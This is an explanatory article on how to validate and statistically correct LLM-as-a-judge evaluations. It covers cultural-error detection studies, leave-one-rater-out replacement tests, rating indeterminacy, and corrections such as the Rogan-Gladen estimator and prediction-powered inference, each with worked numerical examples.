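Still, the judge probably lacked the knowledge to grade these answers. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same 59 questions itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its explanations fully correct. The judges in the financial study had the same weakness. A current model may be more accurate about Igbo customs.

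### Two studies with higher agreement

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models warn users who are about to break a local norm by accident. They wrote 100 requests for each of ten countries, and in each request the problem is one small detail. For example, a user in Türkiye might ask for help with a larger task and mention in passing a plan to throw bread away, which is disrespectful there. A good response does the task and points out the problem.

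A judge model then decided whether each response had recognised the problem. GPT-5.2 agreed with native speakers on 87.6% of 350 responses from seven countries, a kappa of 0.75. In five of those countries the team tried three judges, whose kappas ranged from 0.71 to 0.77. Chance agreement works out at about 50%, so "recognised" and "not recognised" must have been about equally common, which makes these kappas easier to interpret than the ones for Igbo content. However, only one person per country supplied the human verdicts.

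Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, had GPT-5 grade models' explanations of why some behaviour is or isn't acceptable in a culture. It scored four qualities:

- coverage, whether the explanation contains the essential parts of a known norm
- specificity, whether it reflects the norm of the right subgroup and not just of the country
- connotation, whether it interprets a cultural symbol correctly
- coherence, whether it connects the person, the situation and the norm

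GPT-5's scores on 400 explanations correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with those of three trained raters. The raters also agreed fairly well with one another, with alphas of 0.65 to 0.79. GPT-5 and the raters disagreed strongly on about a fifth of the explanations, most often over distinctions between subgroups.

These results may be somewhat optimistic. After studying the disagreements, Vo and Koyejo adjusted the coherence scores for length, which raised that correlation from 0.75 to 0.81, but they don't describe testing the adjustment on new explanations. They also don't report the raters' cultural backgrounds, and three people can't be natives of all the cultures in the four datasets, one of which covers 145 countries. The ratings measure whether an explanation matches a written norm, even if local people might object to that norm.

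### Checking for a known problem

Judges did much better in the last two studies than in the search for errors. One likely reason is that they knew what to look for:

| Study | The judge's task | What the prompt points out | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Decide whether a response noticed a problem | A short version of the request that isolates the problem | Kappa of 0.71–0.77 |
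| Vo and Koyejo | Decide whether an explanation fits a norm or symbol | The norm, or the symbol | Correlation of 0.72–0.81 |
| Ochieng and colleagues | Score a story's cultural fit | General types of cultural detail | Correlation of 0.26–0.89 |
| *JuICE* | Find every error | Nothing specific | F1 of at most 0.51 |

The studies in the table used different measures, texts, judges and human standards, so the numbers in the last column can't be used to work out how much the extra information helped. But other results in these studies also suggest that it helps. The native speakers who had found less than half of the errors accepted most of the rest when they saw them marked and explained. GPT-4o mini chose the right answer to 87.0% of the multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture but gave a fully correct explanation for only 2.3% of the same questions when the options were removed.

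Choi and colleagues made a more direct comparison using the models that answered the requests. Ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average when a short question contained only the culturally sensitive plan, but 49.9% of the time when the same problem was a detail in a longer request. Grok 4.20 dropped from 83.9% to 25.4%, so it could apply most of the norms when shown the plan alone but usually failed to apply them in a longer request. These results may not apply equally to judges, because the models were doing another task, whereas a judge checking for errors is instructed to find them.

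A general criterion is not enough to detect cultural errors. The judges of the African stories had a detailed rubric, and the judge of the Igbo answers had to score whether the content was true, but a judge can't learn from "fits the culture" or "is true" that *umxhentso* is a dance. A useful criterion includes the local knowledge, such as "does the story treat the scent of jasmine as simply pleasant, although many Indonesian readers would think of funerals?"

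An experiment could test whether a judge model misses cultural errors because it doesn't notice them or because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them. In one condition, the judge would search the whole text for errors. In the other, it would answer a specific question about each of the same errors, mixed with questions about passages that local readers consider fine. If it did well only on the specific questions, its main difficulty would be noticing errors. If it did badly in both conditions, it would lack the knowledge.

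Evaluators can already ask local readers to examine a sample of responses, write down what seems wrong, and turn recurring problems into specific criteria for a judge. The judge can then check thousands of responses for those problems. Local readers need to keep examining fresh samples because new responses will contain errors nobody has listed, as happened with the physicians' rubrics for medical answers.

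### Who can speak for a culture

All these studies use a few people as the standard for a whole community. In *JuICE*, annotators had to have spent at least half their lives in the country, and they came mainly from universities and an online recruitment service. Of the Bangladeshi annotators, 93% were men and 71% were under 25, as were 80% of the Koreans. A young man in Dhaka might see nothing wrong with a coffee shop in a story where an older villager would expect a tea stall. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark may overrepresent the errors that younger, more educated speakers notice.

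People from the same country also disagree. American annotators accepted 64% of one another's findings, compared with 87% for Bangladeshis reading Bengali. Most of the errors Americans found were thick, while the Bengali texts contained many simple language mistakes, which are easier to agree on.

Requiring unanimity removes much of this disagreement from the benchmark. Suppose 60% of Bangladeshi readers would object to the coffee shop. Two readers chosen at random would both object only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so the passage would usually not be labelled an error. If a judge flagged it, that would count as a false alarm, even though most readers would object too.

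A country can also be too large a unit for grouping raters. The judges' scores matched those of Luo readers much better than those of Kikuyu readers, though both groups live in Kenya. A validation study with "Kenyan" raters could have hidden this difference. Uzor and colleagues included two Igbo-speaking states with different dialects, but they removed or changed questions on which native speakers could not agree.

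Evaluators should therefore recruit raters from the people who will read the responses, and record their age, region and other relevant background. It also helps to keep each rater's verdict alongside the average or consensus. If six of ten readers object to a passage, an evaluator can then see whether the six have something in common, and whether the judge's verdicts consistently match those of one group.

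## Testing whether a judge can replace a human rater

When people disagree about an answer, no judge can match them all. A judge that matches the majority of raters 70% of the time may therefore be poor at one task and as good as any person at another. To interpret the figure, an evaluator needs to know how often a single human rater matches the others.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared ten datasets in which several people had labelled the same items. Two people agreed 86% of the time about the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but only 33% of the time when choosing among 16 types of relationship between two words. GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of the word pairs, which is much less alarming given how rarely people agreed with each other.

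### What a majority vote hides

Evaluators often combine several people's ratings into one label by majority vote and compare the judge with that label. Suppose three American and two Indonesian readers check 100 passages from stories set in Indonesia for cultural errors:

| Passages | Three American readers | Two Indonesian readers | Majority vote | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
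| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | Fine | Wrong | Fine | Fine |

The judge matches the majority on all 100 passages but misses 10 of the 20 errors that the Indonesian readers noticed, such as presenting jasmine as just a pleasant smell. The majority labels can't show these misses, because the Indonesian readers were outvoted.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

Calderon and colleagues designed a test that keeps each rater's verdicts separate. The idea is to see whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of its own members does. It has six steps:

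1. At least three people label the same items, and the judge labels them too.
2. The evaluator leaves out one rater. For each item, the evaluator calculates the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the left-out rater. For numerical scores, the distance from the remaining raters' scores replaces the share.
3. The evaluator counts how often the judge matches the remaining raters at least as well as the left-out rater does, and how often the reverse is true. Ties count for both.
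4. The evaluator subtracts an allowance, ε, from the left-out rater's result, because a judge costs less than a person. A statistical test then shows whether the judge's result is significantly higher than what remains.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every rater and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The winning rate is the share of raters whom the judge beats. A judge with a winning rate of 0.5 or more passes.

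For example, suppose three crowdworkers and a judge mark 100 condolence messages as acceptable or flawed. All three people agree with the judge on 60 messages and disagree with it on 8. On another 26, one person disagrees with the judge and the other two people. That person is rater 1 on 4 messages, rater 2 on 8 and rater 3 on 14. On the last 6, two people disagree with the judge and one agrees with it.

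With rater 1 left out, the judge matches the other two people better on the 4 messages where rater 1 stood alone. Rater 1 matches them better on the 8 messages where all three people contradicted the judge. The remaining 88 messages are ties. With an allowance of 0.1, the results are:

| Left-out rater | Judge matches better | Rater matches better | Judge's result | Rater's result | p-value | Does the judge win? |
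|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.043 | No |
| Rater 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.007 | Yes |
| Rater 3 | 14 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | Yes |

The p-values come from a t-test. Each message gets a value d, which is 1 if the rater matches better, −1 if the judge does and 0 for a tie. With d̄ as the average of these values, s as their standard deviation and n as the number of messages,

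t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n)

For rater 1, d̄ is 0.04 and s is 0.346, so t = (0.04 − 0.10)/0.0346 = −1.73.

Rater 1's p-value of 0.043 would normally count as significant, but running three tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value is low by chance. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction therefore sets stricter limits. With three tests, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05/(3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)) = 0.009, and the limits for the next two are 0.018 and 0.027. Rater 1's p-value is the largest of the three and is above the 0.027 limit, so the judge beats only the other two raters. Its winning rate is 2/3, or 0.67, and it passes.

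### How much the allowance matters

The judge in this example passes only because of the allowance, ε. It would beat none of the three raters with ε = 0 and all three with ε = 0.2.

Results for real judges are just as sensitive to the allowance. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models and found that nearly all failed on nearly every dataset when it was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. They suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, who cost more.

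Under this rule, a judge of medical advice gets more leeway than a judge of restaurant reviews, although its mistakes could do more harm. The paper lets researchers take the consequences of mistakes into account, and those evaluating medical answers have good reason to choose an allowance smaller than 0.2. Researchers should also choose the value before they see the results, since a large one can turn a failure into a pass.

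### Which judges passed

Calderon's team tested six models from 2024 and earlier. On each of the ten datasets except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt. GPT-4o matched the majority of experts on 68% of the MT-Bench comparisons but beat none of the experts, while it passed on the word pairs despite matching the majority only 38% of the time. MT-Bench had fewer items per rater, about 82 compared with 172 for the word pairs, which made it harder for any judge to win. Still, the contrast shows why a fixed target such as "70% agreement" is a poor rule.

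Results also varied within a dataset. In one set of ratings of the emotional support that language models gave to young queer people, every judge passed the test for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the ten qualities. Those four tended to require more emotional intelligence or knowledge of context. An evaluator should therefore test each criterion separately.

The test can favour a judge that hardly distinguishes between answers. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B was the only model that also gave mostly top scores. It matched the other raters at least as well as the left-out person did 87% of the time, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores over the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight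 to the rarer scores in such cases.

The judge of the Indonesian stories would also pass, beating all five readers even though it misses half the errors that Indonesians see. It gives the same verdicts as each American reader, so it ties with them on every passage, which is enough to beat them with any allowance above zero. When the evaluator leaves out an Indonesian reader, three of the remaining four readers are American, so the judge matches the group better than the Indonesian does on the ten disputed passages.

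### Testing each group of raters

The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical with crowdworkers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the judge's label, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. They repeat this 300 times with new random samples.

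By default, the judge may increase the disagreement among people by at most 10%. If three people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the judge may add at most 0.04. The judge passes if a test at the 5% significance level shows that the alpha with the judge included is above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. With a standard prompt, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The share rose to 47% when the team took the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, although choosing the best of several results also makes a pass by chance more likely.

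Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed the test on restaurant reviews, and none passed it on persuasiveness. For persuasiveness, agreement among the three human raters (alpha) was 0.31, and it fell to 0.06 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of them.

One dataset of pictures also had known correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

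The team then looked for the same problem as in the Indonesian example in DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people of different ages, education levels, genders and races rated for safety. Four models passed when the test drew raters from the whole pool. When the team ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters.

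These failures do not prove that the three models misjudge what Latinx users consider safe. A judge fails the test whenever the evidence is too weak to show that it is good enough, and all three models were tested against the same ratings, which may be noisy. But an evaluator who had tested only the whole pool would have had no reason to test each group separately. Testing by group costs much more because every item needs at least three raters from each group.

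### When people hardly agree at all

A judge can also pass because the human labels contain little to match. Suppose a judge answers at random. Three raters form three pairs, and after the judge replaces one of them, only one pair still consists of two people. If people's alpha is R, the new alpha is about R/3, so the loss is 2R/3. With the 10% allowance, the random judge stays within the limit if

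2R/3 < 0.1 × (1 − R)

which is true when R is below about 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random judges began to pass when people's alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall short of this. People's alpha was 0.01 for preferences between computer-generated voices, so a pass there would say almost nothing about the judge.

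Calderon's earlier test has a similar weakness, because an evaluator could recruit careless raters whom any judge would beat. Both teams therefore want evaluators to publish how well the raters agree with each other next to the judge's result. Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge and the raters share.

### How CreativityPrism used the test

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, used the alternative annotator test to validate judges for a creativity benchmark. The benchmark combines eight tasks, from short stories to programming, and scores models on quality, novelty and diversity. Judges score five of the tasks.

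The team kept a subjective measure only if agreement among three people reached a Fleiss's kappa of at least 0.4 and the judge passed the test. Among the measures it kept, kappa ranged from 0.40 for original thought in stories to 0.66 for original themes.

The first condition makes sense for the test, since a judge can't match a standard that people don't share. But it means the remaining scores describe only the parts of creativity on which these raters agreed. A low kappa may mean that the instructions were vague, the raters were careless, or people have different tastes. If tastes differ, dropping the measure removes a real part of creativity because it is subjective.

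The loss could be substantial, since the story task comes from the 2024 test in which experts rated stories on 14 dimensions, and only five of those dimensions appear among the validated measures. Some decisions were also close. Original thought had a kappa of exactly 0.40, and with three experts for each of 48 stories, chance could easily move a kappa by 0.1. With different stories, the team might have dropped this dimension or kept another.

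For the other tasks, the ten raters were doctoral students or faculty in computer science. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these raters were not experts in creativity and that the samples were small. People outside computer science might agree about different things, so a benchmark built on their judgments could keep different measures.

All the judges passed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team could try up to four. They started with Qwen2.5-72B and, after each failure, moved on to GPT-4.1, then the average of the two, and finally the judge from the paper that had introduced the task. If four unsuitable judges each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The true figure is probably lower because all the attempts use the same human labels, but testing the chosen judge again on new items would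 remove the doubt.

### Items with more than one reasonable verdict

Both replacement tests normally use one verdict from each person on each item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can distort the choice of judge. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater considers two verdicts reasonable, for example because the rubric can be read in more than one way. If the form allows only one verdict, the rater has to choose, and people and models may tend to choose differently.

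Suppose people check 100 condolence messages. Sixty are clearly acceptable or clearly flawed. The other 40 say that the dead man "is at peace now", which raters find slightly presumptuous but defensible. Forced to choose, they call all 40 acceptable. An evaluator compares two judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the 60 clear messages | 50 | 58 |
| "Acceptable" verdicts on the 40 unclear messages | 40 | 10 |
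| Agreement with people's forced choices | 90% | 68% |
| Agreement when either verdict counts on unclear messages | 90% | 98% |

Judge A scores better on the forced choices, even though it makes five times as many mistakes as judge B on the clear messages. Judge B looks worse only because it resolves the unclear cases differently.

Guerdan's team therefore asks raters for a response set, meaning every verdict they consider reasonable. The team compared response sets with forced choices on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though the usual gap may be much smaller.

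With response sets, any judge will look good if the rubric is so vague that raters accept every verdict. Evaluators should therefore report how many verdicts raters accepted on average.

Response sets also don't solve the problem of minority readings. An Indonesian reader may consider "wrong" the only reasonable verdict on the jasmine passage, while an American reader accepts only "fine". Neither is undecided, so letting them select several verdicts doesn't change their answers. An evaluator still has to compare the judge with each group.

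### Separating consistency from agreement with people

A judge can fail to match human raters because its scores are unstable or because it consistently applies a different standard. A better prompt or repeated runs might fix the first problem, but the second may require a new rubric or a different judge.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats a score as evidence of a hidden quantity, such as a student's ability or an answer's quality. The team uses a version for graded scores, the graded response model. In its standard form, the probability that an answer of quality θ gets a score of at least k is

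P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here b_k is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher, so a strict judge has high values of b_k. The value a measures how well the judge separates better answers from worse ones. Suppose b_4 is 1 and an answer has a quality of 2. If a is 2, the answer has an 88% chance of scoring at least 4. If a is 0.5, the chance is only 62%, so the score is much less informative about the answer's quality.

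The researchers first check whether a judge's measurements stay stable when the prompt is reworded, then whether the measurements correspond to people's assessments of quality. They applied both checks to seven judges and report that the results help identify causes of unreliability.

The method can help an evaluator see what is wrong with a judge, but the replacement test is still needed to decide whether to use the judge. Both depend on the human ratings, and a model fitted to the pooled ratings of Americans and Indonesians could hide the same ten errors that a majority vote hides.

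### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST invited comments until 31 March, including on important practices missing from the draft, but did not plan to publish the comments.

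The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and refers readers to it for more detail on scoring. It is written for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations developed. It asks evaluators to:

- decide explicitly whether automated scoring suits the quality they want to measure
- compare the judge's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample
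- check the judge for bias and calibration, which means whether its scores are at the right level
- adjust prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final results
- keep records of the judge's outputs

It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring how well they agree, and correcting scores statistically. If evaluators also applied the rule about separate items to validation, that would address the problem with CreativityPrism's choice of judges.

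The document does not specify how closely a judge must agree with people, how many raters an evaluator needs or who they should be. Its bibliography includes the work by Guerdan and colleagues, but the guidance does not mention items with several reasonable verdicts. An evaluator could follow it by comparing a judge with a single rater who had to choose one verdict for each item.

The guidance on judges also leaves out culture and language. The introduction mentions that developers deploy AI across languages, but the document does not recommend validating a judge separately in each language or with raters from each culture. NIST's announcement mentions neither subject. The gap is surprising because in the Network's own joint test, the judge disagreed with people far more in Japanese than in Kiswahili.

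A representative sample might not reveal such a difference. A sample of 100 answers from a benchmark in ten languages would include about ten per language. A judge that disagrees with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, as in that test, would still match them on all ten about one time in eight. Omar and colleagues found that a replacement test often needs about 100 items. With three raters per item, testing the judge separately in each of the ten languages would take about 3,000 human labels.

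## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

Human labels show whether a judge passes a test and how often it errs in each direction. An evaluator can use those error rates to correct the judge's scores on thousands of unlabelled answers.

### Two error rates

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge of the 100 condolence messages has a TPR of 78/80 = 0.975 and a TNR of 0.40, which is the same as its recall for flawed messages.

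*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study at the National University of Singapore, measured both rates. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, marking a comment invalid if it was incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

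Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges. Overall accuracy hides this weakness, because only about 7.5% of the labelled comments were invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, while a judge that accepted everything would be right about 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest.

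A lenient judge raises every model's score, and it also shrinks the gaps between models. If a share θ of a model's answers is right, the judge will on average accept

observed score = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

With rates of 0.96 and 0.25, two models would score as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 70% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 57.6% | 67.2% |
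| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| Observed score | 87.6% | 89.7% |

B's lead shrinks from ten points to 2.1. With 500 answers per model, a true ten-point lead would be clear (z = 3.33), but a 2.1-point lead could easily be due to chance (z = 1.05).

### Reversing the errors

An evaluator who knows both rates can solve the equation for the true share:

θ = (observed score + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

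For model A, the formula gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1)/(0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126/0.21 = 0.60, and for model B it gives 0.147/0.21 = 0.70. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the rate at which the judge accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the observed score 4.8 times larger, and dividing by 0.05 would make it 20 times larger. If J is zero, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, and its scores contain no information about the model.

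The two rates are also only estimates. Suppose the judge's true TNR is 0.25. If the estimate from the labelled sample is 0.20, Model A's corrected score is 47.5% instead of 60%. If the estimate is 0.30, the corrected score is 67.7%. Errors of this size are common with 100 wrong answers in the sample.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses this variance:

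[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Here p is the observed score, n is the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people labelled. Suppose the lenient judge scores 10,000 of model A's answers, and people label 100 wrong and 100 right ones. The standard error is 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 80%. Judging more answers would hardly narrow it, because the first term contributes about 2% of the variance. If the evaluator ignored the judge and had people label 200 random answers, the interval would run from 53% to 67%.

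The correction removes the bias, but with a poor judge it can give a worse estimate than the labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with an unlimited supply of judged answers and equal true positive and true negative rates, both rates have to be above about 0.85 for the judge to help. At 0.90, it helps for models that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

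They also suggest choosing the mix of labelled answers to shorten the interval, with

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − TNR)/(1 − TPR))

This rule assumes that both rates are close to 1. For the lenient judge and model A, it assigns 76 of 200 labels to wrong answers, while the full variance formula assigns about 119. The rule can also be hard to apply, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until people have labelled them.

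### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average score without estimating the two rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The estimate has two parts:

estimate = judge's average on many unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

Suppose a judge accepts 76% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, people accept 140 and the judge accepts 154. The average difference is (140 − 154)/200 = −0.07, so the corrected score is 69%.

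This can be more precise than the labels alone because the difference is zero wherever the judge and people agree. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. The judge disagrees with people on 15% of answers, wrongly accepting 7.5% and wrongly rejecting 7.5%. With 200 labels alone, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032. With prediction-powered inference, it is

√(0.7 × 0.3/10,000 + 0.15/200) = 0.028

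An evaluator would need about 272 labels to reach that precision without the judge.

Plain prediction-powered inference does worse than the labels alone when the judge is poor. In this example, that happens once the judge and people disagree on more than about 21% of answers. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic solved the problem in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average on labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

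A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels. In the example it is 0.63, and the 200 human labels then give as precise an estimate as about 336 would alone, or 341 with an unlimited supply of judged answers.

The judge in this example has a TPR of 0.893 and a TNR of 0.75, so the error-rate formula also applies:

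| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labels alone | 0.032 | 200 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.039 | 136 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.028 | 272 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.025 | 336 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that plain prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. They assume that verdicts are yes-or-no and that the labelled answers are drawn at random from the same pool as the unlabelled ones.

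The method also works for scores on a scale and for comparisons between models. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested it on six collections of machine translations with human scores. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 labelled source texts and 800 unlabelled ones, and estimated the difference between two translation systems. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, a language model judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

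When judged answers vastly outnumber labelled ones, the share of labels that a judge saves is about ρ², the square of the correlation between its scores and people's. For a comparison of two systems, the correlation is between the judge's score differences and people's on the same texts. A correlation of 0.5 saves only 25% of the labels, and 0.7 saves 49%. For the yes-or-no score of a single model,

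ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(TPR + TNR − 1)² / (p(1 − p))

On the programming feedback, a judge with rates of 0.96 and 0.25 would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught twice as many invalid comments but also rejected many more valid ones, so the reduction would be about the same.

Gao and colleagues recommend having both systems translate the same texts. Using different texts for each system raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the collection. They also warn that the standard significance test can produce false positives when there are few labels, and they propose a permutation test instead.

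### A limit on the savings

The best weighting still can't save many labels when the judge is weaker than the model it tests. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a judge saves at most half of them. The proof has four conditions:

- the human labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes or no
- people label a simple random sample of answers
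- the estimate is unbiased
- the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right

An example shows where the limit comes from. A model gets 90% of its answers right. The judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects an equal number of right ones, so it agrees with people 90% of the time. Half of its rejections are mistakes, but only human labels can reveal that proportion. With the best weighting of the judge's scores, each human label is worth 1.8 human labels used without the judge. If the model improves and the judge still catches every wrong answer while rejecting an equal number of right ones, this figure approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

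The gain is at most a factor of two and can be far smaller. In the example above, a judge with 85% agreement made 200 labels worth about 341 for a model that was right 70% of the time. If the same judge tests a model that is right 90% of the time, and its 15% disagreement is still split evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, 200 labels are worth at most 206. The gain shrinks because most of the judge's rejections are now mistakes, even though it still agrees with people 85% of the time.

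Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible gains on real tests. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the gains stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gains somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses.

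The limit does not apply if judging is much easier than answering, for example because the judge has a verified answer key. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could make each human label as informative as up to four labels without a judge. Dividing the questions into groups and correcting each group separately can also help, but at the frontier it rarely more than doubled the information from each label.

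Without correction, a judge that is weaker than the models it scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer key is the judge's own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 of the other 20, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, a model matches the key only when it is wrong too. A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 and B scores 80 + 5 = 85, though B is the better model.

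### Estimating biases and model differences together

With several judges and several models, an evaluator can estimate the judges' error rates and the models' accuracies in one calculation. Jain and colleagues had 196 scores, one for each pair of judge and model. They looked for the 14 accuracies and 28 error rates that best explained these scores, while keeping the estimates close to the human labels where those existed.

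Without human labels, the largest error in a model's estimated accuracy averaged 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model's feedback made the method about as good as the best panel rule, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges did. With labels for five models, the error fell to 1.2 points, but this is an average of six predictions, because each test had only one labelled model left to predict. The test was also fairly easy because the labelled models were so similar. Guessing that each was as accurate as the average of the other five would have given an average error of only 2.3 points. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's own summary, reports that the labelling took about 200 hours.

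Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe a more general regression framework. It treats each score as the result of several effects that add up:

hidden score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + effect of this grader on this model

Estimated cut-off points then convert the hidden score into a grade, such as 1 to 10. A grader can be a person or a judge. Suppose people and a judge from model A's family give these average grades:

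| Grader | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge from A's family | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The judge's grades are one point higher on average, which doesn't affect the ranking. But the judge adds 1.5 points to A's grade and only 0.5 to B's, which doubles A's lead from 1 point to 2. The last term in the equation captures this difference. Without that term, a simple regression on equal numbers of human and judge grades would put A's lead at 1.5 points, halfway between the human and judge figures.

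The framework can also account for answer length, question difficulty and differences between individual graders. When there are many graders, it treats people and judges as two groups and estimates each group's average and each grader's deviation from it, which helps when some graders have scored only a few answers. Every estimate has an uncertainty range.

The regression can separate random disagreement from systematic disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, most of the disagreement between graders came from people giving consistently higher grades. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which on its own would suggest that the judges were useless, but it rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average effect. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how to use the method but not how well it works on real judges.

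NIST recommends related statistical models for a different purpose, which is to separate an AI model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its likely accuracy on all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

### Labelled samples that differ from the rest

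Every correction assumes that the labelled answers represent the unlabelled ones in some way. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between human and judge scores to be the same in both groups. The error-rate correction requires only the judge's true positive and true negative rates to be the same, so it still works if the labelled sample has a different share of right answers.

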